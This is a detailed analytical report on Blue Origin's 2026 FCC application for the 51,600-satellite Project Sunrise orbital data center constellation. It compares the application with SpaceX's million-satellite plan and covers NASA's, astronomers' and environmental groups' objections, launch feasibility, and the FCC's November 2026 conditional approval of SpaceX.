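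The competition argument is the most specific to Blue Origin, because when Blue Origin applied, SpaceX was the only company with both a large rocket fleet and an application for orbital data centers. The environmental argument is less clear. Blue Origin called the satellites "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure" but also said they would relieve American communities by moving computing off the ground. If demand is as "insatiable" as Blue Origin wrote, companies may well build both the satellites and the ground data centers, which would not help a town worried about its water.

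Blue Origin also claimed that free sunlight and the absence of land costs would "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity". Marginal cost is the cost of adding one more unit, which here means building and launching another satellite. Those are the expensive parts, while electricity is nearly free once a satellite is in orbit. The application contains no cost figures to test the claim.

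Launch costs depend on New Glenn, which Blue Origin described as "capable of delivering 70 metric tons into orbit". That figure is for a planned larger version. Blue Origin has advertised about 45 metric tons for the version it has flown.

### The waivers

Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive six rules, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). The rules cover the processing round, deployment milestones, the surety bond, the completeness of the application and the data on Schedule S.

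Blue Origin argued that it did not need a processing round because its satellites would not shut anyone else out of the frequency band. It said they would need little bandwidth for control signals and their transmitters could switch to whatever frequencies were free. It cited earlier cases in which the FCC had waived the procedure, including Iridium's, which SpaceX had also cited. It also cited a 2024 decision in favor of SpaceX's second-generation Starlink system as evidence that the agency sometimes approves systems without opening a new round. Blue Origin added that a quick approval would reduce the demand for land, water and power on the ground sooner.

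Without a waiver of the milestones, Blue Origin would have to launch 25,800 satellites in six years, or about 12 a day, and then twice as many a day for three more years. The company said it could not be warehousing spectrum, because it was asking for no priority in the band. It also quoted doubts about the value of a bond for such systems, which the FCC had expressed in its 2025 proposal to rewrite the satellite rules. It did not argue that the launch rate was impossible or propose a slower timetable.

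Blue Origin's argument against deadlines has the same gap as SpaceX's, because it covers frequencies but not the altitudes that 51,600 satellites would occupy. It also depends on the FCC granting the company's request to skip the processing round. Blue Origin reasoned that skipping the round would leave it without priority, and that without priority it needed no deadlines. If the FCC insisted on a round, most of this argument would no longer apply.

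Blue Origin also asked the FCC to accept an incomplete application. It said the satellite's design "is currently being matured" and that it would revise its plan for limiting orbital debris as the design progressed. In the meantime, it described its intentions and promised to comply with the rules. This was more candid and legally safer than SpaceX's approach, because SpaceX had not requested a waiver for its missing debris information. But Blue Origin did not ask to be excused from the debris rules, so it still had to give the FCC a full plan.

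Blue Origin said it was impracticable to enter every satellite's orbit on Schedule S, and instead supplied the highest and lowest values and some examples in between. The excuse is weaker than it was for SpaceX, whose sample layout had 1,544 orbital planes. Blue Origin would have at most about 172, all of one type, and could have listed them in a short spreadsheet.

RCR Wireless reported that Blue Origin's application described its proposal and SpaceX's as "similarly situated", but the main text of the application does not contain that phrase and never mentions SpaceX's data centers. The phrase would matter because American courts expect an agency to treat similarly situated applicants alike or explain why it has not. Such a comparison stood to help Blue Origin if the FCC granted SpaceX's waivers and hurt it if the agency sent SpaceX's application back. The two sets of waiver requests still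 make the resemblance between the proposals obvious.

### What Blue Origin left out

The main text does not give the satellites' mass, size, working life or computing power, the cost of the system, or the date of the first launch. ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* also noted the lack of detail about the satellites.

Without a figure for computing power, it is hard to judge even what kind of project this is. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of processors, the system would have about 5 gigawatts, as much as several of the largest data centers on the ground. With 10 kilowatts each, it would have half a gigawatt, which a company could provide at a single site. Luke Pearce, an analyst at CCS Insight, told RCR Wireless that Blue Origin's plan was "far more realistic" than SpaceX's, contrasting Bezos's timeline of a couple of decades with Musk's of three to five years.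 That comparison fairly reflects the two men's public statements, but Blue Origin put no timetable in its application.

Blue Origin promised to bring each satellite down within five years of the end of its working life, ISS Tracker reported. The American Astronomical Society understood this to mean that all 51,600 would burn up in the atmosphere. This plan is simpler than SpaceX's, which would leave some old satellites in higher orbits, but it is demanding for the highest satellites. To drop from 1,800 km into the atmosphere with one firing of its engine, a satellite has to slow down by about 430 metres per second, compared with 130 from 500 km, so it would have to keep a good deal of fuel in reserve for years. If its engine failed at 1,800 km, the thin air there would take many centuries to bring it down.

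Blue Origin also said it would design and operate the satellites to "minimize impacts on the astronomy community". This promise takes up three sentences of the technical annex and includes no brightness limit, according to the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), which DarkSky International and two other groups sent to the FCC.

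### NASA's comments

The FCC accepted the application for filing on 17 April, 29 days after Blue Origin submitted it. SpaceX had waited five days. The FCC had also issued a separate public notice for SpaceX's application, while Blue Origin's appeared in a routine four-page list with requests from the satellite operators Intelsat and Astranis. The FCC reserved the right to return any application on the list if it later found, on closer examination, that the application broke the rules.

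NASA filed its comments on 30 April, and the trade press reported them on 5 May. *NASA objects to Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites* (Forrester, 2026) quotes a passage in which NASA thanked Blue Origin for promising to share its satellites' positions and planned maneuvers. But NASA said that "the absence of an orbital debris mitigation plan" and the thin technical detail left it unsure whether the system would be safe. It also warned that the system might reduce the number of safe launch times, because the range of altitudes was so wide and the orbits were described so vaguely.

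Forrester's headline calls NASA's comments an objection, which is a little strong. In the passages he quotes, NASA asks for early and continuing technical talks with Blue Origin and does not ask the FCC to refuse the license. NASA had also sent similar comments on other large systems. The criticism still matters because NASA does not compete with Blue Origin and buys lunar landers from it. Blue Origin could hardly dispute the point about debris, because it had told the FCC that its plan was unfinished.

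SatNews reported that NASA was worried about an overlap with the orbits that astronauts use. The International Space Station flies at about 420 km, below all of Project Sunrise's orbits, so the risk to it would come from satellites on their way up or down. If each satellite worked for five years, more than 10,000 a year would have to descend past the station's altitude.

### The astronomers' objections

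In its comments of 19 May, the American Astronomical Society went further than NASA and asked the FCC to deny the application or, failing that, to wait until Blue Origin produced an independently checked study of the system's effects on astronomy. The society objected to the orbit that makes the system attractive for computing, because satellites that are almost always in sunlight can reflect it towards telescopes when lower satellites in other orbits are already in Earth's shadow.

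The society said the satellites would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time and concluded that many observatories would see sunlit satellites all night. The percentage is right only for satellites above roughly 1,100 km. The conclusion is too broad, because a satellite can spoil an image only while it is above the observatory's horizon. These satellites would follow the line between day and night, so most observatories would see them in the hours after dusk and before dawn. Even a satellite at 1,800 km is below the horizon for anyone more than about 4,300 km from the point beneath it.

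The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which the society singled out, would have about four to seven hours around midnight free of the satellites, depending on which way the orbits tilt. The losses at Rubin would still matter because astronomers use the hours near twilight to look for asteroids in the direction of the Sun, where they are hardest to find. Observatories at high latitudes would have some of the satellites in view all night, since the orbits come together near the poles.

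The satellites would also give off heat, and the society warned that their radiators could create an infrared background that would "blind" sensitive instruments used to study stars and planets. A radiator near room temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. The air and the telescope also glow at that wavelength, and astronomers already subtract that light, but thousands of moving heat sources would be harder to subtract than a steady glow. The society did not estimate how bright the satellites would be, which would have required the size and temperature of their radiators.

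The satellites could also interfere with radio astronomy. A transmitter leaks weak signals at multiples of its main frequency, and four times Blue Origin's downlink band is 75.2 to 77.2 GHz, which overlaps a range that radio telescopes use. Careful design can suppress these signals, and the satellites would transmit little if Blue Origin kept the radios as a backup. But processors and power equipment also emit unintended radio noise whenever they run, which in this system would be nearly all the time. The society therefore wanted the FCC to study the combined noise of all the satellites before it waived the processing round.

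The society's last major complaint was about satellites that fall back to Earth. Burning satellites leave fine particles of aluminum oxide in the upper atmosphere, which may affect clouds and the planet's heat balance. Blue Origin had submitted neither a formal environmental assessment nor a formal debris assessment to show that surviving pieces would be harmless. The FCC disregards fragments that land with less than 15 joules of energy, about the impact of a 1.5 kg weight dropped from one metre.

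The society reasonably doubted that the FCC's safety limits were meant for so many re-entries. If each of the 51,600 satellites only just met the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, the expected number of casualties would be about five per generation of the system. Blue Origin could bring that figure close to zero by designing satellites that burn up completely, but it had not yet shown that it would.

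The Secure World Foundation's *SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers* (2026) recommends that the FCC defer or deny the waivers for Blue Origin, SpaceX and the start-up Starcloud until each has supplied enough detail to judge the risks of its full constellation. The FCC would then license a small number of satellites and allow more only if they met set targets. This would suit Project Sunrise well, because Blue Origin could finish the design and test it in orbit before the FCC had to decide whether to approve all 51,600 satellites.

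### The petition for a joint environmental review

On 8 July, Environment America, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, petitioned the FCC to study the environmental effects of all the proposed orbital data centers together. They asked the agency to stop licensing such systems until it had finished the review, and to treat their request as a petition to deny each application until then.

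Their petition covers four applications: SpaceX's for a million satellites, Starcloud's for 88,000, Blue Origin's for 51,600 and Cowboy Space's for 20,000. Blue Origin's satellites make up about 4% of the total. A joint review would therefore mainly have examined SpaceX's plan, while delaying Blue Origin's by just as long. The groups argued that applicants would also benefit, because each could rely on the joint study instead of starting its own.

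The legal basis is the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. The FCC's rules presume that its licenses have no significant effect, but government auditors found in 2022 that the agency had not explained why this still made sense for large satellite systems. In 2025 the FCC proposed to exclude operations in space from the law altogether, arguing that they take place outside the United States. The groups replied that the law excludes only decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction, which is a strong argument given the law's wording. A decision that adds light to the night sky over Arizona, or particles to the air above it, would not be excluded.

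The case for a *joint* review is less secure. The groups relied on *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 coal mining case in which the Supreme Court said an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and their effects add up. The four applications fit that description, but the environmental group in that case lost because the government had no plan for the region as a whole. The groups also cited a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the scope of an environmental study. That ruling would help the FCC more than its critics.

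The FCC relaxed its environmental rules for space activities in September and continued licensing, approving SpaceX's system in November. Jan Hasselman, a senior attorney at the law firm representing the groups, had already said in Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will."

### SpaceX's filings, Blue Origin's reply and the state of the case

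SpaceX commented on Project Sunrise at least twice. On 20 March, one day after the application, it sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition and asked the agency to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin. On 18 May it added its own criticisms. According to DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, SpaceX said Blue Origin had given inconsistent information about how the system would operate, and that its antennas were inefficient and could cause harmful interference. The complaint about inconsistency may refer to Blue Origin's two accounts of its radio use.

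Amazon and Viasat do not appear to have filed anything on Project Sunrise. In their petition, the three groups surveyed the objections to each application and cited a Viasat filing against Starcloud, but no filing from either company on Blue Origin's plan. They mentioned Amazon in connection with that plan only because they confused it with Blue Origin, writing that SpaceX and Amazon were opposing each other's applications. Amazon had reason to take an interest, since its internet satellites fly at around 600 km, within the altitude range Blue Origin requested.

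Blue Origin answered its critics on 28 May. On astronomy, it said its application already contained "multiple commitments" and that it was "exploring a multi-faceted approach to reducing the visibility of satellites". The reply did not satisfy the three groups, who pointed out in July that it still lacked technical details. Exploring an approach does not commit the company to making its satellites fainter, whereas the FCC could enforce a brightness limit written into the license.

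The FCC had not announced a decision on Project Sunrise by early December 2026. It had approved SpaceX's system on 25 November, as Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also reported. According to Szondy, this was the first US authorization of its kind. SpaceX had waited 299 days for approval. If the FCC took as long over Blue Origin's application, it would decide in mid-January 2027. Blue Origin also hoped to fly New Glenn again that month.

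## Amazon's objections applied to Project Sunrise

On 20 March 2026, the day after Blue Origin applied, SpaceX sent the FCC a letter with a copy of Amazon's petition. SpaceX asked the agency to apply the petition's "substantive and procedural arguments" to Project Sunrise and to give the two applications "equitable and consistent review and treatment", Payload reported. Cecilia Tenge-Rietberg sent the letter, according to The Daily Perspective's *SpaceX Takes Aim at Amazon's Satellite Datacenter Objection* (2026). Four days earlier she had signed the filing in which SpaceX called Amazon's claims baseless.

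SpaceX could gain from repeating Amazon's arguments against Blue Origin even if it did not believe them. If the FCC accepted the arguments and sent SpaceX's application back, it would have a reason to send Blue Origin's back too, which would keep Blue Origin from getting ahead. If the FCC rejected them in SpaceX's case, SpaceX would have lost nothing by raising them.

Several reports mixed up the two companies. Payload wrote that SpaceX wanted the FCC to consider "Blue Origin's objections", although the sentence it quoted from the letter names Amazon's petition. The Daily Perspective, which used AI to write its article, attributed the phrase "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" to a letter from Blue Origin, but it comes from Amazon Leo. RCR Wireless wrote that Blue Origin had called SpaceX's filing "unrealistic", which was Amazon's word. Blue Origin had only asked for a condition on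 SpaceX's license, but these mistakes make it look as if the company contradicted itself within two weeks.

The FCC could not simply apply Amazon's petition to Project Sunrise, because the facts Amazon's lawyer swore to were about SpaceX. The table compares the two companies' original applications and lists a verdict on each objection.

| Amazon's objection | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Does it apply to Project Sunrise? |
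|---|---|---|---|
| Missing orbital data | Sample planes only | Sample orbits, with 300–1,000 satellites per plane | Fully |
| Missing radio data | Sample beams; radios for backup | Sample data; radios also for routine use | Fully |
| Undecided satellite design | Still designing the satellites | Design "currently being matured" | Fully |
| Wide altitude range | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,800 km | Fully |
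| No proper collision or re-entry analysis | Answers to each FCC question, many of them promises | Unfinished plan and promises to comply | Fully on the facts, less well in law |
| Unclear or unreliable disposal | Re-entry, high orbits or orbits around the Sun | Re-entry | In part |
| "Up to" wording | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 51,600 | Fully, but weak evidence |
| No milestones or bond | Asked to waive both | Asked to waive both | Fully |
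| No international filing | Promised for later | Promised for later | Fully, but weak evidence |
| Crowding of sun-synchronous orbits | About half of the satellites | All of the satellites | In part |
| Impossible launch rate | 221 years at the 2025 rate | 11.4 years at the 2025 rate | In part |
| Control of access to space | About 70 times today's active satellites | 3.6 times today's active satellites | Hardly |

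### Orbits, radios and satellite design

Amazon based its complaint about orbits on the FCC's list of required orbital data, which applies to systems of any size. SpaceX supplied data for "representative planes", and Blue Origin supplied "a representative sample". Blue Origin gave a range for the number of satellites per plane, which SpaceX had not done in January. But the top of that range is more than three times the bottom, so the number of planes is just as uncertain.

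Blue Origin also had less excuse than SpaceX for not listing its orbital planes, because it had far fewer of them and they were all of one type. It would have needed to give little more than an altitude, a number of satellites and their positions for each plane. Six weeks after Blue Origin applied, NASA was still complaining about "the ambiguity of orbital parameters", as Forrester reported.

Both companies asked for the same radio frequencies. SpaceX described a sample channel 5 MHz wide and said its satellites might use up to 100 such channels, enough to fill the whole downlink band. Blue Origin said its control signals would need little bandwidth. But SpaceX later said that normally none of its satellites would be transmitting by radio, while Blue Origin also wanted to use its radios for routine operations. If 1% of Blue Origin's satellites transmitted at once, there would be 516 transmitters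 in the band. Blue Origin's system, though smaller, could therefore use the frequencies more than SpaceX's, so gaps in its radio data matter more than the same gaps in SpaceX's.

Amazon's complaint about the undecided design applies equally to Project Sunrise. SpaceX planned "different versions of satellite hardware" and Blue Origin planned "multiple versions of satellite hardware". Neither company described any version in its application. The American Astronomical Society could say only that Blue Origin's satellites were "presumably very large". SpaceX disclosed the size and weight of its lower-flying satellites in late May, after FCC staff asked. In July, environmental groups were still complaining that Blue Origin had not supplied technical details.

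Blue Origin's altitude range was 1,300 km wide and lay within the 1,500 km range that SpaceX had requested. If spread evenly, Blue Origin's satellites would number about 40 per kilometre of altitude, compared with 667 for SpaceX's. That would reduce crowding, but it would not help other operators plan, because Blue Origin's satellites might be near any orbit between 500 and 1,800 km. By November, SpaceX's published range had shrunk to 500–1,002 km, according to Szondy. Blue Origin's range was then 2.6 times as wide, so this objection applied more to Blue Origin than to SpaceX.

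### Collisions and re-entry

Amazon accused SpaceX of mostly repeating the wording of the rules in its ten pages on space safety. By that standard, Blue Origin did worse. SpaceX went through the FCC's debris questions one at a time and committed to a specific threshold for moving its satellites. Blue Origin's technical annex covers debris under three headings: disposal, collisions with large objects and the creation of debris. Blue Origin told the FCC that it had deferred its "design plans and certifications" until the design was ready. NASA did not count this as a debris plan. The astronomical society noted that Blue Origin had not said how crowded it assumed the orbits would become.

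Amazon's legal argument applies less well to Blue Origin than to SpaceX, because Blue Origin requested a waiver that covered its unfinished debris plan and SpaceX did not. Amazon's petition therefore gives the FCC stronger grounds for doubting Blue Origin's safety analysis than SpaceX's, but weaker grounds for immediately returning Blue Origin's application. The FCC could still delay the license until Blue Origin finished the plan.

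The analysis matters even for the smaller system because the FCC's safety limits apply to each satellite separately, so a large system can meet them and still have many accidents. If every satellite had the maximum allowed 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object, Blue Origin could expect 52 collisions per generation of satellites, and SpaceX 1,000. With a five-year life, that would be about ten a year for Blue Origin and 200 for SpaceX. At the limit for re-entry risk, Blue Origin could expect about five casualties per generation, or about one a year.

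These figures are upper limits, and satellites that can steer should collide far less often. But even ten collisions a year would be a disaster. One collision between two satellites in 2009 produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Blue Origin had to show that its satellites would stay well below the limit, not just promise to comply with the rules.

### Disposal

Amazon criticized SpaceX for not choosing among several ways to dispose of old satellites, and it feared collisions in the high orbits where SpaceX might leave some of them. These objections hardly apply to Blue Origin, which chose re-entry for all its satellites.

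Amazon's doubts about reliability do apply to Project Sunrise, although the numbers are smaller. If 1% of disposals failed, Blue Origin would leave 516 dead satellites in orbit per generation, compared with SpaceX's 10,000. Blue Origin would leave 10,000 if 19% of its disposals failed. At the FCC's minimum disposal success rate of 90%, it would leave 5,160, more than a third of the number of satellites working at the end of 2025.

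SpaceX at least had evidence that it could do better than the minimum. It said it had operated more than 10,000 satellites over seven years with only one event that created debris, which occurred at low speed shortly after deployment. Amazon argued that this record might not apply to a very different satellite. Blue Origin has no comparable record because it has never operated a large satellite system.

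Re-entry also adds traffic, as SpaceX pointed out when it explained its own plan, because old satellites have to pass through the busy lower orbits a second time. If Blue Origin spread its satellites evenly and replaced them every five years, about 9,500 a year would descend past 600 km, where Amazon's internet satellites fly. If its rockets released new satellites below that altitude, another 9,500 a year would climb past it, for a total of about 52 crossings a day. Amazon had complained about the cost of steering around SpaceX's satellites, and it has the same practical reason to want details from Blue Origin.

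### "Up to", deadlines and the international filing

Amazon called SpaceX's "up to" one million satellites "a ceiling without a floor". Blue Origin used the same wording when it told the FCC that its system would "consist of up to 51,600 satellites". SpaceX said it would submit its information to the International Telecommunication Union "at the appropriate time", and Blue Origin likewise said it would do so "when appropriate". Amazon saw both the wording and the missing filing as signs that SpaceX had no real plan, and to be consistent it would have to say the same of Blue Origin. But both points are weak evidence against either company.

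The waiver of deadlines is more important. SpaceX, in its *Waiver Requests*, and Blue Origin both said there was no risk of warehousing because they sought no priority in the radio band. Amazon's objection that a company without deadlines could tie up orbits as well as spectrum applies to both.

The objection is stronger against Blue Origin in one respect. Under the usual rules, SpaceX would have had to launch an average of 83,000 satellites a year for six years to deploy half of its system, about 18 times the number launched worldwide in 2025. The FCC could learn little about whether SpaceX was serious from a deadline that no company could meet. Blue Origin would have to launch an average of 4,300 a year, slightly fewer than the whole world launched in 2025. That would be extremely hard, but the FCC could judge how serious Blue Origin was by the number in orbit after six years. It could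 then reduce the license to the satellites in operation.

The bond would make little difference to either company. At its maximum of $5 million, it would cost SpaceX $5 per satellite and Blue Origin about $97, while each Blue Origin satellite will probably cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Amazon's petition does not help the FCC decide Blue Origin's request to skip a processing round. SpaceX said Amazon had opposed its requests to waive the processing round and the bond, but the passage SpaceX cited discusses only the milestones and the bond. The astronomical society opposed the processing round waiver for Project Sunrise.

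### Crowding in sun-synchronous orbits

All of Blue Origin's satellites would be in sun-synchronous orbits, and SpaceX's sample layout put about 499,000 satellites there. Blue Origin's system is 19 times smaller than SpaceX's overall, but only about ten times smaller in the orbits Amazon was most concerned about.

The spacing of satellites in a ring greatly affects how often other satellites pass close to them. An imaging satellite at 700 km that crosses the equator at 10:30 a.m. would cross a dawn-dusk ring at exactly the same altitude about 29 times a day. Assuming random timing, it would pass within 1 km of a satellite in the ring once or twice a day if the ring held 1,000 of Blue Origin's satellites, and about 17 times a day if it were one of SpaceX's rings of more than 11,000.

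The imaging satellite could avoid most of these encounters by flying a few kilometres higher or lower, because Blue Origin's rings would probably be 8 to 25 km apart. Amazon predicted that SpaceX's broad bands would act as "exclusion zones". Blue Origin's rings are unlikely to do so with this spacing, although other operators would still have to know exactly where they were.

The American Astronomical Society predicted frequent close encounters because of Blue Origin's "criss-crossing orbits". Most of these would probably involve other companies' satellites. Blue Origin's own orbital planes would all follow the line between day and night at different altitudes, so satellites in one plane would rarely come near those in another.

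SpaceX's constellation could be the most troublesome for Project Sunrise, because SpaceX and Blue Origin both want dawn-dusk orbits, which get the steadiest sunlight. A satellite in such an orbit can travel either north or south on the dawn side. If both companies chose the same direction, their orbits would be almost parallel and satellites at similar altitudes would move slowly relative to each other, but if they chose opposite directions, satellites at the same altitude would meet nearly head-on at about 15 km per second. With full tables of both systems' orbits, the companies could spot and fix this problem before launching anything.

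### The launch arithmetic for 51,600 satellites

Amazon's calculations are much less damaging to Blue Origin than to SpaceX. The table uses Amazon's assumptions, which are the 4,526 satellites launched worldwide in 2025, a five-year life and a 99% disposal success rate. The last two rows show the number of pairs of satellites that could in principle meet, based on 14,300 active satellites at the end of 2025.

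| | SpaceX | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,000,000 | 51,600 |
| Time needed at the 2025 launch rate | 221 years | 11.4 years |
| Replacements per year | 200,000 | 10,320 |
| Replacements compared with 2025 launches | 44 times | 2.3 times |
| Failed disposals per generation | 10,000 | 516 |
| New pairs with satellites already in orbit | 14 billion | 740 million |
| Pairs within the system | 500 billion | 1.3 billion |

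Like Amazon's estimate of 221 years, the estimate of 11.4 years is too optimistic because it ignores satellites that wear out before the constellation is complete. Once those are counted, launching at the 2025 rate could sustain about 22,600 satellites, or 44% of Project Sunrise, so Blue Origin could not complete it at that rate even with every rocket on Earth.

Launch rates would not have to rise very far, though. The number of satellites launched grew by 54% from 2024 to 2025, and two more years of such growth would take the yearly world total past 10,320. Blue Origin could not use all of those launches, but a somewhat larger launch industry could support the whole system, while SpaceX's million satellites would need a far larger one.

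Most of the figures are proportional to the number of satellites, so Blue Origin's are about 19 times smaller. The number of satellite pairs within the system is about 375 times smaller because it depends on the square of the number of satellites, so Blue Origin would find it much simpler to keep its satellites away from one another.

Project Sunrise could do less harm than SpaceX's system because it is smaller, but Amazon's other arguments apply equally to both. If Blue Origin does not disclose its orbits, the FCC will be just as short of information, and other operators will be no better able to calculate the danger from 51,600 satellites than from a million. A license without deadlines would also last just as long for either company, and the FCC would have equally little power to make either one build its system.

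Project Sunrise is small compared with SpaceX's orbital data center plan, but it would still have more satellites than the 42,000 SpaceX plans for Starlink. Pairs of one Project Sunrise satellite and one existing satellite would outnumber today's pairs of existing satellites by about seven to one. That would mean a lot of extra work for other operators, but it is far from the "near-total control" over launch orbits that Amazon feared SpaceX would gain.

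### Blue Origin's rockets

Blue Origin's plan is more modest than SpaceX's, but the company also has less experience launching satellites. When it applied, New Glenn had flown only twice and the company had launched no TeraWave satellites, according to AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise*. New Glenn flew once more before the explosion in May.

Blue Origin has not published the weight of its satellites, so the number of flights it needs is uncertain. The table shows results for a one-tonne satellite and for a three-tonne satellite like SpaceX's lower-flying ones. Both cases use 45 tonnes per New Glenn flight, the advertised capacity of the current version. The rocket can carry less than that to high sun-synchronous orbits, so the real number of flights would be higher.

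| | One-tonne satellites | Three-tonne satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the full system | 51,600 tonnes | 154,800 tonnes |
| Time needed at the 2025 world rate, by mass | 16 years | 48 years |
| New Glenn flights for the full system | 1,147 | 3,440 |
| New Glenn flights per year for replacements | 229 | 688 |

US regulators allow New Glenn 12 flights a year and are considering 50. At 50 flights a year, carrying nothing else, Blue Origin could launch 2,250 one-tonne satellites or 750 three-tonne ones annually. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 11,250 of the lighter satellites (about 22% of the system) or 3,750 of the heavier ones (about 7%). The planned larger version of New Glenn, which Blue Origin says will carry 70 tonnes, would raise these numbers by a little over half.

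Other satellites will also take up many of New Glenn's flights. TeraWave needs more than 5,000 satellites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Origin Unveils Satellite Service to Feed Data Center Demand* (2026). At least some of them have to launch first because Project Sunrise would send its data through them. Amazon also has 144 New Glenn flights on order, including 120 added in December 2026. Blue Origin could buy launches from another company to launch faster, but the largest supplier is SpaceX.

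SpaceX's launch record is far better. It launched about 3,850 satellites in 2025, and at that rate it could launch all of Project Sunrise's satellites in a little over 13 years, ignoring replacements and differences in weight. But its own plan requires 200,000 replacements a year, about 52 times its 2025 total, and the satellites would be much heavier. According to RCR Wireless, the CCS Insight analyst who called Bezos's plan "far more realistic" also thought the advantage could shift to SpaceX, because Starship would carry more and cost less per launch.

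Blue Origin's full system is therefore more feasible for the launch industry as a whole, but less feasible for Blue Origin to build soon. SpaceX is much more likely to launch the first thousand data-center satellites. Neither company has shown that it could launch its full system, so planning fewer satellites is a poor reason to excuse Blue Origin from deadlines.

### Whether the FCC should treat them alike

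The best reason to treat the two applications differently is that SpaceX's system could do more damage. Wrongly approving Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites would be a serious mistake, but it would leave other companies more room than wrongly approving SpaceX's million. Blue Origin also proposed a simpler arrangement of orbits and a single disposal method, and it admitted that its debris plan was unfinished. Approving Project Sunrise could also give SpaceX a competitor in a market it might otherwise have to itself.

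Different treatment could also favor SpaceX. The FCC would ask more of SpaceX if it looked mainly at size, but more of Blue Origin if it looked mainly at experience. SpaceX has operated thousands of satellites safely, and it gave the FCC a sample layout and later a collision analysis for part of its system. The Secure World Foundation, which wanted close scrutiny of all these plans, credited SpaceX with leadership in operational safety and in limiting debris.

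One argument for treating the two applications alike is that both companies applied under the same rules for the same frequencies, left out much of the same information and gave much the same reasons for wanting no deadlines. Another is that an exemption for smaller systems would be easy to abuse. If 51,600 satellites were few enough to avoid a full review, a company that wanted a million could split them into 20 applications of 50,000 each.

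The stronger case is for applying the same rules to both companies, requiring each to disclose its orbits, finish its debris analysis and show progress by fixed dates. The FCC could then adjust its conditions to the size of each system, for example by limiting how many satellites each company may launch before a review. The Secure World Foundation recommended phased approval of this kind. It also wanted the FCC to open a separate inquiry into the combined effects of very large systems, which cannot be measured by comparing two applications.

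### What the petition commits Blue Origin to

Amazon's petition does not bind Blue Origin, a separate company that filed its own, milder comments. American courts sometimes bar a party that won with one argument from taking the opposite position in a later case. That rule would not help SpaceX, because Blue Origin did not make Amazon's arguments and Amazon had not won with them.

SpaceX's letter put those arguments in the Project Sunrise record, where the FCC could weigh them on their merits. If the agency accepted an argument against SpaceX, it would need a good reason not to apply it to Blue Origin. If it rejected an argument because it rested on a misreading of the rules, Blue Origin would benefit too. But if the rejection depended on something particular to SpaceX, such as its safety record, Blue Origin would still have to answer the argument.

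The petition is more awkward for Amazon, which told the FCC that it had "serious concerns" about avoiding collisions with a speculative system near its own satellites. Blue Origin has since proposed one that covers the same altitudes. If Amazon supported Project Sunrise without asking for the missing details, SpaceX could quote the petition against it. Silence is easier to defend, since no company has to oppose every application, but it makes Amazon's concern look selective.

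SpaceX's statements also help Blue Origin. In answering Amazon, SpaceX said its million satellites would leave room for "multiple competing similarly-sized systems", so it would have trouble arguing now that there is no room for a system one-nineteenth as large. SpaceX also said that a company using its radios without protection cannot warehouse spectrum, and Blue Origin made the same argument three days later.

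Blue Origin's comments of 6 March are a better guide to what it has accepted. It wanted SpaceX's license to state that a license gives no right to particular orbital shells, so it could hardly object to the same statement in its own. SpaceX had called this a truism, so both companies would have little reason to complain if the FCC put the condition on both licenses.

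## The FCC's approval of the SpaceX system in November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's system, refusing Amazon's request to dismiss the application. Amazon still got part of what it wanted. The FCC fixed the satellites' orbits, restricted their radios and set deployment deadlines, and it put off deciding how SpaceX may dispose of satellites from the higher orbits. Headlines such as KGTV's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) omitted these limits. The FCC labelled the decision "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026).

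### The terms of the license

The FCC allows SpaceX to operate up to one million satellites, which will communicate mainly by laser. They may use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, for tracking and control signals. The FCC granted the two parts of the Ka-band that SpaceX had requested. According to CircleID, the conditions require SpaceX to coordinate with existing and future satellite operators in those frequencies and bar it from claiming protection from their signals. They also require SpaceX to immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference until it has solved the problem.

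The license runs for 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. This gives SpaceX a small reason to delay the first launch. If it launched in November 2027, the license would expire two years after the final deployment deadline of November 2040, compared with eight years after if it waited until the last permitted day in 2033. SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year, as it already does for Starlink.

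The plan the FCC approved was narrower than the one SpaceX had submitted in January.

| | Application, January 2026 | License, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | SpaceX Orbital Data Center System | Starmind |
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Orbits | Two types, with no list of altitudes | Six approved altitudes, each with its own tilt |
| Deployment deadlines | SpaceX asked for none | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
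| Old satellites from above 600 km | Re-entry, higher orbits or orbits around the Sun | Alternatives to re-entry still undecided |

The upper limit of 1,002 km matches the highest altitude in the sample layout that SpaceX published in March, which it then called only representative. SpaceX had adopted the name Starmind by 22 September, when CSE, an environmental group, answered a later SpaceX filing in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026).

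### Dismissal, speculation and the commissioners' vote

Amazon's main argument was that the FCC had to return the application because it was incomplete. Amazon lost this point when the FCC granted the application, but SpaceX had filled some of the gaps by then. FCC staff had questioned the company in the spring, and Amazon had asked for roughly this as an alternative to dismissal. SpaceX had not listed its orbits in January, but the license specifies six.

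The FCC's approach put everyone else at a disadvantage. SpaceX disclosed the size and weight of its lower satellites in late May, two months after the deadline for replies. Other companies could still write to the agency, as CSE did in September, but they had already used their formal chance to respond, when the plan was much vaguer. If the FCC had dismissed the application and SpaceX had refiled, those companies would have had a new comment period with better information.

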